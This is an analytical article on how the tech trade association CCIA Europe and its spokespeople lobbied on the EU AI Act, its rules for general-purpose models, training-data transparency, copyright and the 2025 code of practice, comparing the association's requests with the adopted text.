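# CCIA Europe's lobbying on the EU AI Act: Daniel Friedlaender, Boniface de Champris and their colleagues

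## CCIA Europe, its spokespeople and the law they lobbied on

CCIA Europe is the Brussels office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association whose members include several of the largest American technology companies. The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, Parliament and the member states adopted it in 2024, and its rules for makers of general-purpose AI models became enforceable in August 2026. CCIA Europe lobbied on it throughout this period, first over the law's contents, then over the code of practice that model makers can sign to show compliance, and from 2025 for a pause and amendments.

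### The association and its members

CCIA was founded in 1972 and has its main office in Washington. It opened its Brussels office in 2009 and also has an office in the United Kingdom. CCIA describes itself as a not-for-profit body and says its members employ more than 1.6 million people. In the United States it goes to court against laws it considers unconstitutional, and its research centre produces economic studies. In Brussels the staff write submissions and host events. CCIA reports that one of these events, a European AI Roundtable on copyright held on 2 June 2026, brought together EU policymakers and other guests.

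The best-known members are large and American. *'AI Act'*, Stieffatre's June 2025 report for the news service Agence Europe, named Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google as members. In September 2026 CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives* page listed people from Amazon, Apple, Google and the satellite company EchoStar, with Amazon's Daniel O'Connor as vice chairman. CCIA (2026) announced on 24 March that Airbnb had joined its European activities, and in the same month it welcomed Nscale, a British company that builds AI computing infrastructure. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, also lists CCIA among its trade associations.

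The AI Act affects these companies differently. Google, Meta and Amazon train general-purpose models, so the duties on model makers apply to them directly. Airbnb is more likely to be covered as a deployer, a company that uses AI in its own business. Nscale supplies computing power. A trade association needs positions that all its members can accept, and calls for clarity and less paperwork are easy to agree on.

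The office's spending is harder to establish. Lobbyists in Brussels declare their costs and staff in the EU Transparency Register, a public database run jointly by the Commission, Parliament and Council. LobbyFacts' *Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)*, a data card from an NGO project that archives the register, lists lobbying costs of €400,000 to €499,999 for 2018 and the equivalent of four full-time lobbyists. It also lists 49 meetings with the Commission, in data that run to September 2021. These numbers mostly describe the office before the AI Act was proposed. The team has probably grown since. CCIA Europe's staff page listed eleven posts in October 2026, though that count includes communications staff and so isn't directly comparable with the earlier four.

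Register figures call for some caution because registration is voluntary, registrants report costs in bands, and nobody can fine them for getting the numbers wrong. In *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), the NGOs LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory say they suspect that trade associations declare only a fraction of what they spend on influence. Both groups campaign for a binding register, and the results of their 2025 complaint only partly support their suspicion. The register's staff found nine companies and associations that had substantially under-reported, but the corrections added €2.45 million to declared budgets, while reductions and deleted entries removed more than €45 million.

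The members also lobby on their own account, with far more money. As of May 2026, according to LobbyControl, Meta declared at least €10 million a year, Amazon €9 million and Apple €8 million. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) cites the same two NGOs' estimate that the tech industry as a whole spends €151 million a year, over 50% more than four years earlier. CCIA's budget is likely to be a small part of that sum, even if it has multiplied since 2018. The association is probably useful to a company like Meta mainly because it can present a demand as the view of an industry, without any one firm's name on it.

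### The people who speak for it

Christian Borggreen headed CCIA's Brussels office when the Commission proposed the Act. According to his profile on the website of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, he joined CCIA in August 2014 from the US Mission to the EU, where he had advised American officials on digital policy. He was still in charge in February 2023, when CCIA (2023) announced that Boniface de Champris had joined as a policy manager to expand its work on AI.

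Daniel Friedlaender took over that autumn. CCIA (2023) announced his appointment on 20 September, in the middle of the trilogues, the closed talks in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle the final text of a law. The association had already published its position paper for those talks in July. Friedlaender began as a political staffer in Canada, later represented the global recording industry, and from 2016 ran the Brussels office of the broadcaster Sky. Record companies and broadcasters depend on copyright, and many now want payment or control when AI developers train on their works. He had therefore worked for industries that often oppose AI developers on this issue before he joined the developers' side. On his appointment he said that he knew heavily regulated sectors, and that rules should not work as "an extra layer of red tape" or as protectionism.

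De Champris is the AI specialist. CCIA's *Boniface de Champris* profile lists degrees in French and German law, a master's in law and artificial intelligence, a traineeship in the Commission's Legal Service and a period as a public affairs consultant. He later became senior policy manager, according to *Boniface de Champris*, a biography from the legal publisher Lexxion. CCIA (2026) promoted him to AI Policy Lead on 11 February and credited him with a central part in its work on the AI Act and the codes of practice. Alexandre Roure, Head of Policy and Deputy Head of Office, ranks above him on policy. According to CCIA's *Alexandre Roure* profile, Roure joined in 2017 from BSA | The Software Alliance, another trade body for software companies, and oversees the office's advocacy across all fields.

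These roles appear to be current. Lobbying.ie's *Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe)* (2026), the association's entry in the Irish lobbying register, lists Friedlaender as the responsible person as of 19 May. Ireland took over the rotating presidency of the Council some weeks later. In October 2026, the staff page still listed the posts of head of office, head of policy and AI Policy Lead.

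Most of these men's statements about the Act come from press releases, where CCIA routinely says the quotation "can be attributed to" the head of office or whoever holds the relevant post. Friedlaender and de Champris are speaking for the association, so their quotations are good evidence of what it wanted that day but weak evidence of what either man privately thinks. For the same reason, the change from Borggreen to Friedlaender does not by itself indicate a change of policy.

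### Rules for uses, and the 2021 welcome

The core of the Act sorts AI systems by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk. The highest level covers practices the law bans, such as social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. Eight bans have applied since February 2025. A ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, takes effect in December 2026. Legislators added it through the AI Omnibus, the package of amendments they adopted in June 2026.

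High-risk systems, the next level down, are legal under strict conditions. The European Commission's examples include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI safety components in surgical robots. Before selling such a system, its provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must set up risk management, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and assess whether the system conforms to the law. European standards bodies write technical standards for meeting these duties, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply. Deployers have lighter duties, such as following the system's instructions. Below this level, the Act mainly requires openness, so a chatbot's users must be able to know that they are dealing with a machine. Most systems fall into the lowest level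 and face no new obligations.

CCIA liked this design. It had answered the Commission's consultations in 2020 and sent in recommendations on 31 March 2021, three weeks before the proposal came out. On the day of the proposal, CCIA said it had long supported a risk-based approach. Borggreen called the approach encouraging and hoped legislators would clarify and target the text further, to spare developers and users "unnecessary red tape". He added that "regulation alone will not make the EU a leader in AI". CCIA thus started out supporting the law and its principle, with reservations about its breadth and cost. It did not oppose the proposal over its fines, which already went up to 6% of a company's global revenue.

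The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Borggreen had welcomed a law that based duties on how AI is used. The maker of a general-purpose model often cannot know what its customers will do with it, and rules for that maker apply to the technology before anyone has chosen a use. A trade association could therefore oppose such rules by citing the principle it had praised. Supporters of the rules could reply that some dangers come from what a model can do, whoever uses it, and that the firm that trained the model is best placed to find them.

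### Rules for models

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made the omission hard to maintain, and the final Act has a separate set of duties for providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Such a model can competently perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into a variety of products. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission added a rule of thumb that a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, images or video.

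Article 53 of the Act gives every GPAI provider four main duties:

- to keep technical documentation on the model and its training, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- to give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits, and to meet their own obligations;
- to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect opt-outs, by which rights holders reserve their works against text and data mining;
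- to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees these models.

The second duty links the two halves of the law. If a software firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's model and an employer uses it to sort applications, the software firm is the provider of a high-risk system and must document how the system behaves. It cannot do so properly without information from the company that trained the model. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the two documentation duties. They must still have a copyright policy and provide a training-data summary, and they lose the exemption if their model poses systemic risk.

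Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, for instance to public health or security. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). Providers must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

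The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary calculations of a computer. For the usual kind of language model, a common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^25, just over the line. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model, despite its size, does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, and it can change the number. Compute is a crude stand-in for danger, but a company can estimate it before training starts, which is more than anyone can say of a model's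 abilities. It also ages. When negotiators settled on the figure in December 2023, GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini Ultra were the only public models that seemed to exceed it. Training runs have grown since, and the same number now catches many more.

Enforcement follows the same division. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Commission alone supervises GPAI models, through the AI Office, so a company like Google faces one regulator instead of 27. The AI Office can demand documents, test a model and require the provider to reduce a risk. As a last resort, the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines for GPAI providers go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

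### From proposal to enforcement

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council, which represents the member states, agrees its negotiating position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position, with duties for "foundation models", and the trilogues begin |
| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement late in the evening |
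| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the final text |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves it |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans apply |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission receives the final code of practice for GPAI models |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of GPAI providers apply |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the AI Omnibus |
| June 2026 | Parliament and Council adopt the AI Omnibus |
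| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce the GPAI rules begin |

For a year, GPAI providers had duties under the AI Act but the Commission could not yet fine them. That year ended on 2 August 2026, the day Euronews published *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

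## The 2023 negotiations and the adopted Act

CCIA Europe set out what it wanted from the trilogues most fully in *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (2023), a July position paper with twelve recommendations. CCIA announced Friedlaender's appointment two months later, so he inherited these positions.

On 11 May 2023, when Parliament's lead committees voted on amendments to the Act, CCIA Europe complained that members were abandoning its risk-based structure. It objected in particular to new copyright rules and to a high-risk label for online platforms' recommender systems, the software that picks which posts or videos a user sees. It repeated the complaint on 14 June, when the full Parliament adopted its position, and warned against rules aimed at particular systems, presumably ChatGPT, merely because the media were talking about them. De Champris said the EU was set to lead on regulation,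 but "whether it will lead on AI innovation still remains to be seen".

### Rules for uses or for models

The paper mainly argues that rules should apply to the uses of AI, not the underlying technology. There is a good case for this. The same language model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants, and only the ranking can keep somebody from getting a job. A duty on the model burdens both uses to address the risk of one. CCIA Europe also pointed out that the Council's wording on general-purpose AI was broad enough to cover simple software that recognises straight lines and other basic shapes, which is not generally considered dangerous.

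From this principle CCIA Europe derived three requests:

- General-purpose systems and foundation models should carry special duties only when somebody uses them in a high-risk area.
- A provider that in good faith forbids high-risk uses in its instructions should be exempt, and so should a company that keeps a model for its own services.
- Responsibility should rest mainly with deployers, because they know what the system is for.

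The own-services exemption would have suited companies like Google and Meta, which run their own models in their products. CCIA Europe argued that such a provider stays in full control, so the risk is very low. That doesn't follow if the product has hundreds of millions of users.

CCIA Europe accepted some duties for model makers. It praised a Parliament clause that required them to give technical documentation and reasonable help to the companies building on their models. It opposed a separate layer of duties for foundation models, but its fallback position was that if legislators insisted on one, the duties should be proportionate and technically feasible.

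CCIA Europe's main example was ChatGPT. Parliament wanted makers of generative models to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, and to build in safeguards against illegal output. CCIA Europe replied that OpenAI could meet such requirements most effectively in the ChatGPT application, not in GPT-3, the underlying model. This is hard to dispute for the notice to users, since a model has no user interface of its own, and the final Act puts that duty on the provider of the chatbot. Safeguards are harder to assign to one or the other, because much of a model's tendency to refuse a request comes from its training. The example also suits CCIA Europe's argument because OpenAI made both the model and the chatbot. A small firm that rents another company's model can filter its inputs and outputs but can't retrain it.

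A company that accesses a model over the internet sees only its answers and cannot inspect the training data or run tests during development. The European Commission gives this dependence on the provider as a reason for the GPAI rules. According to *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024), an analysis by the European think tank Open Future, OpenAI published the exact composition of GPT-3's training data but released nothing comparable for GPT-4. CCIA Europe used GPT-3, the more open of the two models, as its example four months after GPT-4 came out.

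The exemption for forbidden uses is also weak because a provider can easily add a sentence to the instructions forbidding a use, and that sentence may not stop anyone. For AI systems, the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk classification do not let a provider rely on such disclaimers if people are realistically going to use the system for high-risk purposes, according to the law firm Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act*.

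CCIA Europe's principle works better for some kinds of harm than others. It works well for discrimination in hiring, because the law can name the use and find the employer. It works badly for a model that helps someone plan a cyberattack, because cyberattacks are not a listed use of AI and the attacker will not comply with documentation requirements. A law that regulated only uses would not require the model's developer to check whether it can help plan such attacks.

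Parliament had wanted all developers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. CCIA Europe objected that this went far beyond what the makers of high-risk systems had to do. The final Act kept such a duty only for models with systemic risk. CCIA Europe lost on the principle, because the GPAI duties apply however a model is used, but the result is fairly close to its fallback position.

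### Copyright and the open web

CCIA Europe wanted no copyright rules in the Act. Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive allows text and data mining of works that the miner can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has opted out. In CCIA Europe's view, rights holders therefore already decide in advance whether developers may use their works, and a duty to disclose afterwards only adds cost. CCIA Europe also noted that the Commission had recently dismissed the need for additional rules.

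Publishers can opt out, but the opt-out is hard to enforce because they cannot tell from the outside whether a developer complied and must rely on its good faith. Reuters' *Analysis-EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) described training data as one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets.

The association's practical objection was stronger. Parliament's text required developers to publish a summary of their use of copyrighted training data. CCIA Europe called this requirement "impossible to meet" because many systems train on "the entire open web", and developers would in effect have to disclose all of it. It added that much of the data might be a trade secret. Read strictly, Parliament's wording posed a serious problem. Copyright arises without registration, and no database records who owns each photograph or blog post, so developers could not reliably separate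 protected works from the rest.

The adopted wording spares developers from having to sort protected content from unprotected content. Article 53, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires a provider to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", whether or not that content is protected. Recital 107, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and that providers can list the main data collections and describe the other sources in prose.

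The Commission turned this into a form in July 2025. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the following:

- for each type of data, a size within one of three very broad ranges (for text, under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more);
- the name of every large public dataset, with a link where one exists, "large" meaning more than 3% of all the public datasets used for that type of data;
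- for licensed data, only whether such licences exist and what types of data they cover;
- for other private datasets, a name if the dataset is publicly known and otherwise a general description;
- for data the company scraped itself, the names and behaviour of its crawlers, the collection period, the kinds of site visited, and the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content;
- whether the company trained on its users' data or on the output of other AI models;
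- what it did to respect opt-outs and to remove illegal content.

Providers need not list individual works or reveal the exact mix of sources. Small and medium-sized companies list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. For a model on the market before August 2025, a provider that cannot recover some of the information without disproportionate effort may say so and explain the gap.

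The domain list comes closest to what CCIA Europe feared, though it falls far short of listing all the content on the internet. A company that scraped 5 million domains would have to name 500,000 of them. That is a long list, but a crawler works from web addresses, so software can count and rank the domains if the company kept its records. Some of the difficulty is real, and MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of this requirement.

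Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries up to 12 January 2026, when the Commission could not yet impose fines. They found five, none from a major provider. Later counts come from the AI Accountability Lab, Blankvoort and Pandit's research group at Trinity College Dublin. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 a few days after enforcement began in August. By December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, including summaries from Amazon, Google and Meta, all CCIA members. Companies that had published nothing for months released summaries around the time fines became possible, which suggests that they had been unwilling more than unable.

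In August the AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had said which specific websites it crawled. The largest companies have shown that they can fill in the form, but as of August they had not shown that they could complete the part on the open web. The lab's grades are correspondingly poor. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gets a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness, and Meta's Muse Spark gets a C and a D+, while one summary from the French start-up Pleias gets an A+ on both. These grades are an outside group's assessment of quality, and a low one does not establish a breach of the law.

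The warning that the requirement would be "impossible to meet" was thus defensible when applied to Parliament's draft, but it was a poor prediction about the Act. The warning may also have helped to reduce the detail required in the form, making it easier to complete. Open Future had campaigned for precise figures on the size and composition of datasets, and in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* it complained that the AI Office had watered down much of the detail. The Commission says in its notice that it weighed disclosure against trade secrets, the concern CCIA Europe had raised in 2023. It took into account comments from 111 stakeholders, including business associations, rights holders, academics and civil society groups.

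### The "half-baked" deal

Friedlaender was in charge by the time negotiators reached their agreement late on 8 December 2023. CCIA Europe's response the next day, *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023), was much harsher than its welcome in 2021. It said that the text largely departed from the Commission's risk-based approach and imposed stringent obligations on developers of technologies that many other systems are built on. Friedlaender said that "speed seems to have prevailed over quality" and that the economic damage to Europe could be disastrous. The statement warned of an exodus of European AI companies and talent, and de Champris said the Act might chase away the European champions the EU wanted to empower. The statement named one improvement, which was that developers could now show that a system does not pose a high risk.

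The charge of haste is partly fair. Legislators had worked on the Act since 2021, and Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024) reported that the last trilogue lasted 37 hours. But the chapter on general-purpose models was added late, and negotiators were still settling it in the final days. The December deal was political, with the legal wording to follow. Other business groups also worried about unfinished rules. BusinessEurope (2024), the confederation of national employers' federations, said the need for so much secondary legislation and guidance raised significant questions about legal certainty.

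CCIA Europe's warning of an exodus is harder to credit. It concerned European start-ups, yet the strictest new duties applied to models above the compute threshold, and at the time only American models seemed to exceed it. European developers had not left by 2026 either. Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs are among the companies that have published training-data summaries under the Act. This is weak evidence, because a list of complying companies leaves out founders who left early or never started, but CCIA Europe offered less evidence for its prediction.

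CCIA Europe's tone changed once the text was fixed. When the member states' diplomats endorsed the final wording on 2 February 2024, it called this an important step (CCIA Europe, 2024). De Champris still complained that many rules were unclear and that politicians had declared victory prematurely in December, but his main point was that proper implementation would now be crucial. He offered the new AI Office the association's support. Mangin reported for Agence Europe, in *AI Act, several sectoral organisations stress importance of ensuring proper implementation*, that BSA, the software trade body where Roure used to work, made the same point about implementation that week.

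CCIA Europe appears not to have commented on either of the two formal votes. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed on 21 May. A round-up of reactions to the March vote by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes IBM and the trade bodies DigitalEurope and the Information Technology Industry Council, but nobody from CCIA. Neither vote was likely to change the Act's substance, so the association may have seen no need to add to what it said in February.

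### Eight requests and their fate

Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the Act, celebrated the March vote with the words "Democracy one, Lobby zero", according to Brussels Signal's *Digital enforcer Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* (2024). Amnesty International's adviser on AI, whom IAPP also quotes, claimed that the EU had put industry and law enforcement ahead of citizens. The table compares eight of CCIA Europe's requests with Regulation 2024/1689, the Act as adopted in 2024.

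| Request in July 2023 | Where the legislators stood | The adopted Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special duties for GPAI only in high-risk uses | Council close to this; Parliament wanted duties for all foundation models | Duties for every GPAI provider, and more for models with systemic risk (Articles 53 and 55) | Refused |
| Exemption for providers that forbid high-risk uses | In the Council's text | No such exemption for GPAI models | Refused |
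| No new copyright rules | Parliament wanted a summary of protected training data | Copyright policy and a summary of all training content (Article 53) | Refused |
| A way for providers to show that a system in a listed area is not high-risk | Both had a version | Allowed, except for systems that profile people (Article 6) | Granted, with conditions |
| Platforms' recommender systems off the high-risk list | Only Parliament wanted them on it | Not on the list (Annex III) | Granted |
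| Emotion recognition at work allowed for safety | Only Parliament wanted a workplace ban | Ban, except for medical or safety reasons (Article 5) | Granted |
| No export ban on prohibited systems | Only Parliament wanted one | No export ban (Article 2) | Granted |
| No duties for models already on the market unless substantially modified | All three institutions exempted older high-risk systems, not models | Older GPAI models must comply by August 2027 (Article 111) | Refused, with extra time |

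Two of the grants need some detail. The way out of the high-risk class, set out on the European Commission's *Article 6* page in its 2024 form, is open to a system that poses no significant risk of harm because, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task or improves work a person has already finished. The provider makes this assessment itself. CCIA Europe had fought a Parliament plan that would have made providers notify an authority first, and had proposed voluntary notification in its place. The Act has no such prior notification, but the provider must document the assessment and register the system. (The 2026 amendments returned to the high-risk rules.)

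CCIA Europe had warned that Parliament's ban on emotion recognition would outlaw alarms that wake a driver who is dozing off. The final ban, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces, exempts systems intended for medical or safety reasons. The preamble also says that fatigue is not an emotion for the purposes of the Act, so the driver alarm is allowed on either ground. The objection was a good one that named a specific product, and the ban's supporters gave up little by accepting it.

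CCIA Europe's smaller requests had mixed results. Under the recitals of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a system that only confirms that people are who they say they are does not count as biometric identification, as the association had asked. Fraud detection stayed outside the high-risk rules on credit scoring. But legislators kept systems meant to influence elections on the high-risk list. They also kept the phrase "individual behaviour" in the entry on allocating work, though CCIA Europe feared the phrase would cover software that routes calls in a call centre.

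These matches don't prove that CCIA Europe influenced the Act, because in all four rows marked as granted, at least one of the two legislators already held its position. In three of them, Parliament had added something that wasn't in the Council's text, and negotiators often trade such additions away. CCIA Europe may have strengthened the Council's resistance or supplied examples, but the outcome could have been the same without its lobbying.

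Some governments shared some of CCIA Europe's aims and could vote on the Act. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that codes of conduct should govern foundation models instead of binding rules. France and Germany each had a national developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. Brussels Signal's *Not so smart* reported that President Macron publicly called the AI bill "not a good idea". It also reported insiders' claims that minor concessions and some browbeating had won over the French and German governments. A trade association was unlikely to keep binding duties on model makers out of the Act when two of the EU's largest member states could not.

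On the day of the March vote, BusinessEurope, another lobby group, said that the Act "rightly maintains a risk-based framework". CCIA Europe had said that the deal largely abandoned that principle. Most companies in BusinessEurope's national federations buy or use AI, whereas several of CCIA's largest members train the models. For companies that buy or use AI, the Act still sets duties mainly according to how the AI is used.

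## The code of practice for general-purpose AI models

The Act describes the duties of GPAI providers in a few sentences. For instance, it requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them, but does not specify which tests to run, how long to spend on them or who should run them. Legislators left such details to the voluntary code of practice. The drafting of the code gave CCIA Europe a second chance to negotiate duties it had failed to keep out of the law.

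### How experts drafted the code

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the work, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje Schaake. They chaired four working groups (Lacourt, 2024, *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the others with identifying systemic risks, reducing them by technical means, and governing them inside companies. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening session on 30 September 2024. The European Commission later counted more than 1,400 participants over the whole process, with 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

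The experts published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and revised each one after comments. The Act had set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the experts delivered the final text on 10 July, about three weeks before the GPAI duties began to apply. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all GPAI providers, while the chapter on safety and security is only for those whose models pose systemic risk.

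### De Champris on the drafts

CCIA Europe was fairly hopeful about the code at first. *European AI Roundtable Tackles Challenges in Drafting GPAI Code of Practice* (2024) describes an event on the code that it hosted on 16 October 2024 for AI firms, academics, officials and civil society groups. The main speaker was Yann Padova, a lawyer who had co-written a study on the code. He worried that the experts drafting the code could not reconcile the views of almost 1,000 stakeholders, that copyright and other topics outside the Act would distract them, that the code would end up including third-party audits, and that the AI Office would hand core tasks to consultants. De Champris said the deadline was tight but praised participants' "strong resolve". Friedlaender called the code a "make-or-break moment" for AI innovation in Europe.

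CCIA Europe also complained that GPAI providers made up only 5% of the participants. It argued that under the Act providers should help draw up a code, whereas others only "may support" the process. This overstates the providers' role, since under Article 56 the AI Office only "may invite" them.

In *EU AI Act Implementation* (2024), which CCIA Europe published five days after the first draft, de Champris still spoke of a unique opportunity for stakeholders to shape the rules. But a month later, on the day of the second draft, CCIA Europe's *EU's GPAI Code* (2024) called the process rushed and about to derail, and urged the Commission to take control. De Champris warned that "developer adherence to the Code is seriously at risk without major improvements".

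He was only slightly less critical of the third draft, telling Kroet, in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*, that it made "limited progress from its highly problematic predecessor". DOT Europe, another internet lobby group, found the draft somewhat improved. In CCIA Europe's statement of 10 July on the final text, de Champris said that the safety measures were clearer but "overly prescriptive and disproportionate", and that the copyright chapter had got worse.

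### Outside evaluators

CCIA Europe's most serious accusation, made in December 2024, was that the experts had revived ideas that legislators had "explicitly rejected", above all mandatory assessment by third parties. If so, unelected experts were reversing a decision of Parliament and Council, which would be undemocratic even if the idea was good.

The adopted law partly supports this. Article 55, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, requires providers to test their models but does not mention external testing. The preamble does, and according to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, providers should test their models "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Legislators thus declined to make external testing compulsory, but they named it as one of two acceptable methods rather than rejecting it. CCIA Europe cited no vote or negotiating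 text to show a rejection. The idea was also not new in December, because The Decoder had already quoted a requirement for independent expert testing from the code's first draft.

The final wording is in the appendices to Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test it, in addition to its own staff. There are two exceptions:

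- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that was on the market before the code or has already passed a full assessment. It must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and the provider must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm.
- The provider searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

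Signatories can therefore release a modest update to an existing model without external testing, but they generally need it for a much more capable model unless evaluators are unavailable. The second exception addresses a practical concern, since few people can competently test whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon. After release, signatories must also give outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the first exception applies. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days.

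There is a good argument for outside evaluation, because a company that has spent a fortune on a model and wants to launch it next month is badly placed to judge its dangers. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that many companies' published model descriptions leave out safety evaluations. The argument against is partly about security. De Champris said in December that some measures would "directly threaten the safety and security of AI models". He didn't specify which, but letting outsiders use a model without its usual safeguards creates a risk of leaks and misuse. The final code requires evaluators to have security protocols and, for tests after release, allows providers to grant access on their own premises or hardware.

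CCIA Europe was right that the code is stricter than Article 55 on this point, but its claim that legislators had rejected the idea is much weaker. It also said that legislators had rejected different treatment for small and large developers. That claim is weaker still, because the code bases its lighter reporting for small firms on Article 56 of the Act.

### Copyright, from both sides

The European Commission's text of Article 53 requires a provider's copyright policy to identify and respect opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". In July 2025, de Champris said three parts of the code's copyright chapter fell outside the Act's remit. The chapter's text, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, supports his claim more strongly for some parts than for others.

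Signatories must name a contact point and let rights holders submit complaints electronically if they think a company has broken its commitments under the copyright chapter. Signatories must deal with complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is clearly unfounded or repeats one they have answered. The experts added this requirement, which Article 53 doesn't mention, though one can reasonably see a complaints channel as part of a working copyright policy.

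A publisher may want to keep its articles out of AI training but still appear in search results. If one company runs both the search engine and the AI model, the publisher may fear that opting out of training will lose it readers. Under the code, such companies "are encouraged" to prevent this, so De Champris was wrong to call these provisions "specific requirements". Google has an obvious interest in the matter because it runs both a search engine and AI models.

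Signatories' crawlers must obey robots.txt, a file that websites use to list pages crawlers should not visit. Signatories must also respect other machine-readable opt-outs if a standards body has adopted them, or if they are technically workable, widely used and generally agreed in EU-level talks. These requirements clearly fall within Article 53. De Champris's objection that the process was vague was stronger, because in July 2025 developers could not know which methods would be agreed in those talks. The Commission was still consulting on this in December, according to SCL (2025).

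He was also right that the chapter had become stricter since March. Morgan Lewis (2025), a law firm, summarised the third draft as requiring "best efforts" to respect opt-outs other than robots.txt and "reasonable efforts" to avoid piracy sites. In the final text, signatories commit to respecting those opt-outs and avoiding piracy sites, rather than only making efforts to do so, although the piracy rule covers only sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent infringers.

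The March draft had angered rightsholders. Thirty-nine organisations said in their *Joint statement by a coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders* (2025) that it undermined the Act and that "No Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft". They included IFPI, which represents the recording industry, as Friedlaender once did. They mainly argued that because the text and data mining exception depends on lawful access, a developer's efforts to comply cannot substitute for having that access. They also objected that the draft had weakened checks on datasets bought or borrowed from third parties. The draft already contained the complaints procedure that de Champris later listed among the "new" measures, and the coalition dismissed it as "an empty gesture" because companies did not have to resolve complaints.

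The final text met some of these demands, such as firmer wording on opt-outs and a duty to act on complaints. But the chapter states that following it does not amount to compliance with copyright law, which is for the courts to interpret. Rights holders can therefore still sue a signatory, which gets less certainty from the chapter than it might have hoped for.

### Trade secrets and the ten days

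In December 2024, and again in March, de Champris said the code would jeopardise companies' trade secrets. The code does require signatories to disclose a great deal. Before releasing a systemic-risk model, they must send the AI Office a report with their evaluation results and random samples of the model's output in the tests. The report must also broadly describe the techniques they plan to use to develop the model over the next six months, which would interest competitors.

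Competitors will not normally see this information. Under Articles 53 and 55, the Act's confidentiality rules cover information that the authorities obtain, expressly including trade secrets, and outside evaluators who need commercially confidential material must agree to protect it. The remaining danger is a leak, which is more a reason for good security at the AI Office than for withholding the information. CCIA Europe's July statement did not mention trade secrets.

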